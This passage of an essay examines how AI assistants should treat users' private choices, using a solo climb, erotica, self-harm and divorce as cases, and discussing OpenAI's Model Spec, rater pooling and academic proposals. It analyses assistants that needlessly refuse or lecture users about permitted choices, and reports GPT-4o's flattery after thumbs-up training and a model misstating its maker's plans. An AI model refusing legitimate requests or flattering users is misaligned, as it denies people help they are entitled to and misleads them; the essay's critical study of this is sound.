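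The first question is still useful if the developer asks climbers and uses their answers to set a default, such as how many warnings a plan contains. The second shows how tolerant raters are, and Pew's abortion survey suggests that many people have some tolerance even for conduct they think is wrong. But it is still a vote, so where most people would deny travel advice to a gay couple, asking it would only record their intolerance more accurately.

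### What OpenAI's rules leave to the user

Developers also limit what ratings decide by writing rules. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to giving users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible. It also aimed to prevent serious harm to users or others and to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. The risk of a climbing accident could count against the climber's request on both grounds.

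The 2025 edition gave each instruction one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | No contribution to catastrophic risks |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI | Instructions from a business that builds an app on the model |
| User | The user or that business, by saying so | Objectivity |
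| Guideline | The user or that business, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority, where users can override them. A user can get ornate verse by asking for it or by having shown that she likes it. But the business that builds an app outranks its users, so an outdoor-clothing shop's assistant could refuse to discuss solo climbs. OpenAI expects overly restrictive apps to lose customers, but that helps the climber only if she has another assistant to use.

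On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed advice on style, on the grounds that style should follow each user's preferences, language and culture, as shown by the user's own feedback and context (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). For the poem, this comes close to scoping by topic.

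Objectivity is a firmer requirement. A user can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't assume she wants one just because it would please her. In OpenAI's example of someone comparing job offers, the model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. For the climb, it might say that it chose an exposed ridge because she liked the last one.

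Care, another of the five values, includes following relevant social and professional norms. Professional norms could help the climber, since guides know what a good route description contains. Social norms might reintroduce the majority's opinion of people who climb alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

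The rules are clearer about lecturing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it, and that first asking the user to justify the business ethically is a violation. Cigarettes harm far more people than a solo climb does, so it would be strange to demand a justification from the climber. Telling her about avalanche danger is different, because she can use that information without accepting anyone's view of how she should live.

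Legal but risky conduct is harder to classify. Root rules cover behaviour that could "cause direct physical harm to people". A description of a climbing route harms someone only if a climber decides to use it and something then goes wrong, so it probably falls outside that phrase. OpenAI also intended an earlier edition to cover every reason its models should refuse a request, so anyone who wants a refusal must identify the rule that requires it.

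### When training pulls against the rules

A written rule protects the climber only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI says the Spec describes the behaviour the company wants, not how it produces that behaviour. Training can lag behind new rules, miss unusual situations or accidentally teach the wrong thing.

Pooled ratings could cause such an accident. Suppose the rules forbid moralising, but 60 raters in 100 prefer a plan that opens with a lecture. The arithmetic from the poem example then applies, and an assistant that started evenly balanced could end up lecturing 98% of the time. Something similar happened with the GPT-4o update, when OpenAI used thumbs-up feedback as a reward even though its rules discouraged flattery.

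A developer can reduce the conflict by asking raters whether an answer follows the rule instead of which answer they like. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model makes this judgment by applying written principles to the answers. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI's reorganised rules resemble this approach.

Coyne points out that designers choose the principles, but the model draws on its training text to interpret them. Given a principle such as "respect people's choices about their own lives", the model would have to decide whether a solo climb is such a choice, and it might rely on attitudes common in that text. Public opinion can therefore still affect how the model interprets a rule, especially if the rule is vague.

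*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The grader gave its own replies the highest compliance rate, though the researchers had checked the marking guides against human judgements.

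These averages cover everything from honesty to formatting, so they are weak evidence about private choices. Each clause has fewer than three prompts on average, and a model that respected users' choices only 70% of the time would still pass three tests in a row about a third of the time. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They also used simple, everyday requests and an edition of the rules that OpenAI has since revised.

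### Erotica for adults

An adult who asks for an explicit story that only she will read is making about as private a choice as there is. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted about allowing erotica for adult users, according to a contributor to the company's forum in the thread *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The contributor expected the change in December, but ChatGPT had told them that it would never allow explicit content again. (A model's account of its maker's plans is poor evidence of those plans.)

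OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe rules for users under 18 that the company added in December. The notes run to August 2026 and do not mention a launch of erotica for adults. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements, does not mention one either in its entries up to mid-November. Both lists cover models and the Spec, so OpenAI could have changed a ChatGPT setting without the change appearing in them.

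To leave this choice to adults, the company has to know who is an adult. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who ask for an explicit story are under 18, and an age check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of adults as children. It blocks 45 children and 95 adults, and lets 5 children through. A stricter check would probably stop more children but also turn away more adults, so the company has to weigh the two errors even if it has no objection to what adults read.

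### Norms for an assistant's role

Scoping by topic leaves a private choice to the user's own preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even one person's preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They say people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may never have weighed those values against one another. The climber may care about both the summit and her parents' peace of mind without having any rate of exchange between them. Any rate a reward model assigned her would then be invented. Preferences also change over time and conflict between contexts, so a developer who wants to match them must first choose which ones.

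Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit learned rewards to narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. They also think that when ratings are pooled, developers may treat a judgement about one norm, such as harmlessness, as an overall preference. For example, a rater who judges that giving a climber a route is more dangerous than refusing may still think the climber should get it.

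One proposal is that an assistant should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these norms. Human jobs already work somewhat like this. A librarian who disapproves of climbing still fetches a climbing map, while a mountain guide may decline to lead a client up a route she thinks too dangerous. In each case, the job determines which of the worker's opinions matter. The user's taste would still settle the style of a poem, because a good assistant writes the poem the user asked for.

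The climb is a hard case because a general assistant resembles both the librarian and the guide, whose roles suggest different answers. The librarian's role seems closer, since the assistant only supplies information and won't be climbing, but people could reasonably disagree.

Negotiation might also reintroduce nosy preferences, because some participants would want an assistant that talks climbers out of climbing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for rules that people can justify to one another instead of maximising total preference satisfaction. The climber can complain that a refusal wrecks her plans, while a stranger can complain only that he dislikes those plans, so her complaint seems stronger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present all this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

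### Personalisation within bounds

Gârbacea keeps preferences as the target but limits how far an assistant may adapt to them. She calls this bounded personalisation, and cites 2023 work by Kirk and others for her argument from autonomy. She would let an assistant freely vary behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, length and technical level, but keep facts and safety-critical information the same for everyone. For the cases in between, which are value-laden subjects, sensitive content and vulnerable users, she would allow personalisation with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

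A climber could therefore have a plan written in a breezy or a dry tone, but the hours of daylight would be the same in either. Her tolerance for risk probably belongs in the middle category. Gârbacea wants a system to behave conservatively or ask when it is unsure what its user prefers. For the climb, it should ask how much risk she accepts, since she may not notice a wrong guess.

Gârbacea is inconsistent about whether harm to users should limit personalisation. Her table of what must stay universal lists content that harms third parties, but her description of the table adds content that could harm users. Under the table's rule, the climber can have her bold route. The addition could let the developer overrule anyone's wish to take a risk, which would leave little to personalise except style.

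### Hard cases

Self-harm is an obvious test of scoping by topic. Its most direct effects fall on the person who does it, so this approach would seem to leave the decision to her. OpenAI instead groups instructions for self-harm with advice that helps somebody commit violence. One justification is Mill's exception for a person who is delirious or too agitated to think. A request made in a crisis may be poor evidence of what she would want a week later, and she may not live to change her mind. A rule against helping with suicide need not cover a climber, who accepts a risk of dying but wants to survive.

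Pooled ratings are a weak guide to the right reply in a crisis, because most raters don't know what helps. OpenAI used a form of scoping by aspect when it drew on mental health experts to update GPT-5 for users in distress.

Children are an easier case in principle, because Mill never meant his rule for them. OpenAI puts teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, but wants its models neither to condescend to teenagers nor to treat them as adults. Under its rules for 13- to 17-year-olds, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities and offer safer alternatives. If a 16-year-old asks for the solo winter route, the model should presumably suggest a guided course instead, but a 16-year-old who asks for a poem about autumn can have it in a plain or ornate style. Errors in the age check therefore affect climbers as well as readers of erotica.

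Addiction raises the question of which of the user's choices to respect. A man might tell his assistant in January not to help him gamble, then ask for betting tips in March. The assistant has a strong reason to follow his earlier instruction, as with the user who wanted ruthless criticism of her manuscript. Without such an instruction, the assistant could explain the odds and ask whether he has set himself a limit, but a refusal would rest on somebody else's guess about what he really wants.

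A person can also come to depend on the assistant. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec, meant to discourage behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Users can't switch this off, although some of PRISM's participants wanted emotional support and adults are entitled to decide how they spend their own time. The rule is easier to defend than a ban on climbing advice because it partly restrains the company, which may profit from users' reliance. It could still frustrate a lonely adult who understands all this and wants a companion anyway.

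On Mill's test, the climb is no longer purely self-regarding if the climber has a small son who depends on her. That doesn't mean raters should decide whether she goes. Parents also ride motorcycles and work on fishing boats, and the raters know nothing about her savings or the sister who would take the boy in. The assistant can bring up her son and suggest an earlier time to turn back. If she asks how to take him up the route with her, she would be endangering someone who can't consent, so her own tolerance for risk no longer settles the question.

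Cultures also differ on what is private. In India, where most adults disapprove of divorce, many people may regard a marriage as the business of two families. An assistant should take this into account when an Indian woman asks how to leave her husband, since it affects what her relatives may do and how she might tell them. But it shouldn't adopt the majority's view. The best policy seems to be to use local norms as information and leave the decision to her, although this means the assistant sides with her against any relative who thinks the family should decide.

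### Who draws the boundary

His complaint applies to scoping in general. Calling divorce, climbing or erotica private is a value judgement, and people disagree about it. A developer who takes these questions away from the majority therefore seems to need a collective decision about which questions to take. Coyne meets the same problem when he splits ratings into separate aspects, because someone has to settle conflicts between them. He concludes that his three roles apply again to deciding who should do this.

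The objection is correct, but it applies equally to pooling. A developer who trains on every comparison has also drawn a boundary, one that lets raters settle all questions about private life, probably without anyone having argued for it.

A vote on which choices to leave to individuals can also protect choices that the same people would reject one at a time. Suppose each of ten legal pastimes has a different tenth of the population as devotees, and 60% of everyone else disapproves of it. Then 54% of the population (0.9 × 0.6) opposes each one, so ten separate votes would stop an assistant from helping with any of them, and everyone would lose help with her own. If a single vote to let adults get help with any legal pastime passes, each person keeps help with her own and puts up with the other nine. Anyone who cares more about her own pastime than about stopping other people's has reason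 to vote yes.

This reasoning works less well for people who have no unusual pastime or who care a lot about what strangers do. It also assumes a fair vote, but companies now mostly draw the boundary themselves. OpenAI takes public comments, but its own staff write the Spec and approve the changes. Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them, as legal systems do despite disagreement about values. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Anthropic's method, a representative group of the public chooses the principles.

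Publishing the boundary helps even when a company has drawn it alone. Coyne warns that developers can appear to pass responsibility to their raters while keeping control of the result. If a pooled score leads an assistant to refuse the climber, the company can say that people preferred this. A written rule would show her that the company made the decision, so she could argue with it.

A representative group could still draw the boundary badly. In Nigeria, where nearly all adults disapprove of homosexuality, an assembly might well decide that a gay man's holiday with his boyfriend is not a private matter. Anyone who thinks the assistant should help him plan it anyway can't appeal to the procedure. They have to argue, as Mill did, that other people's disgust is no reason to interfere, a moral claim that many of those people would reject.
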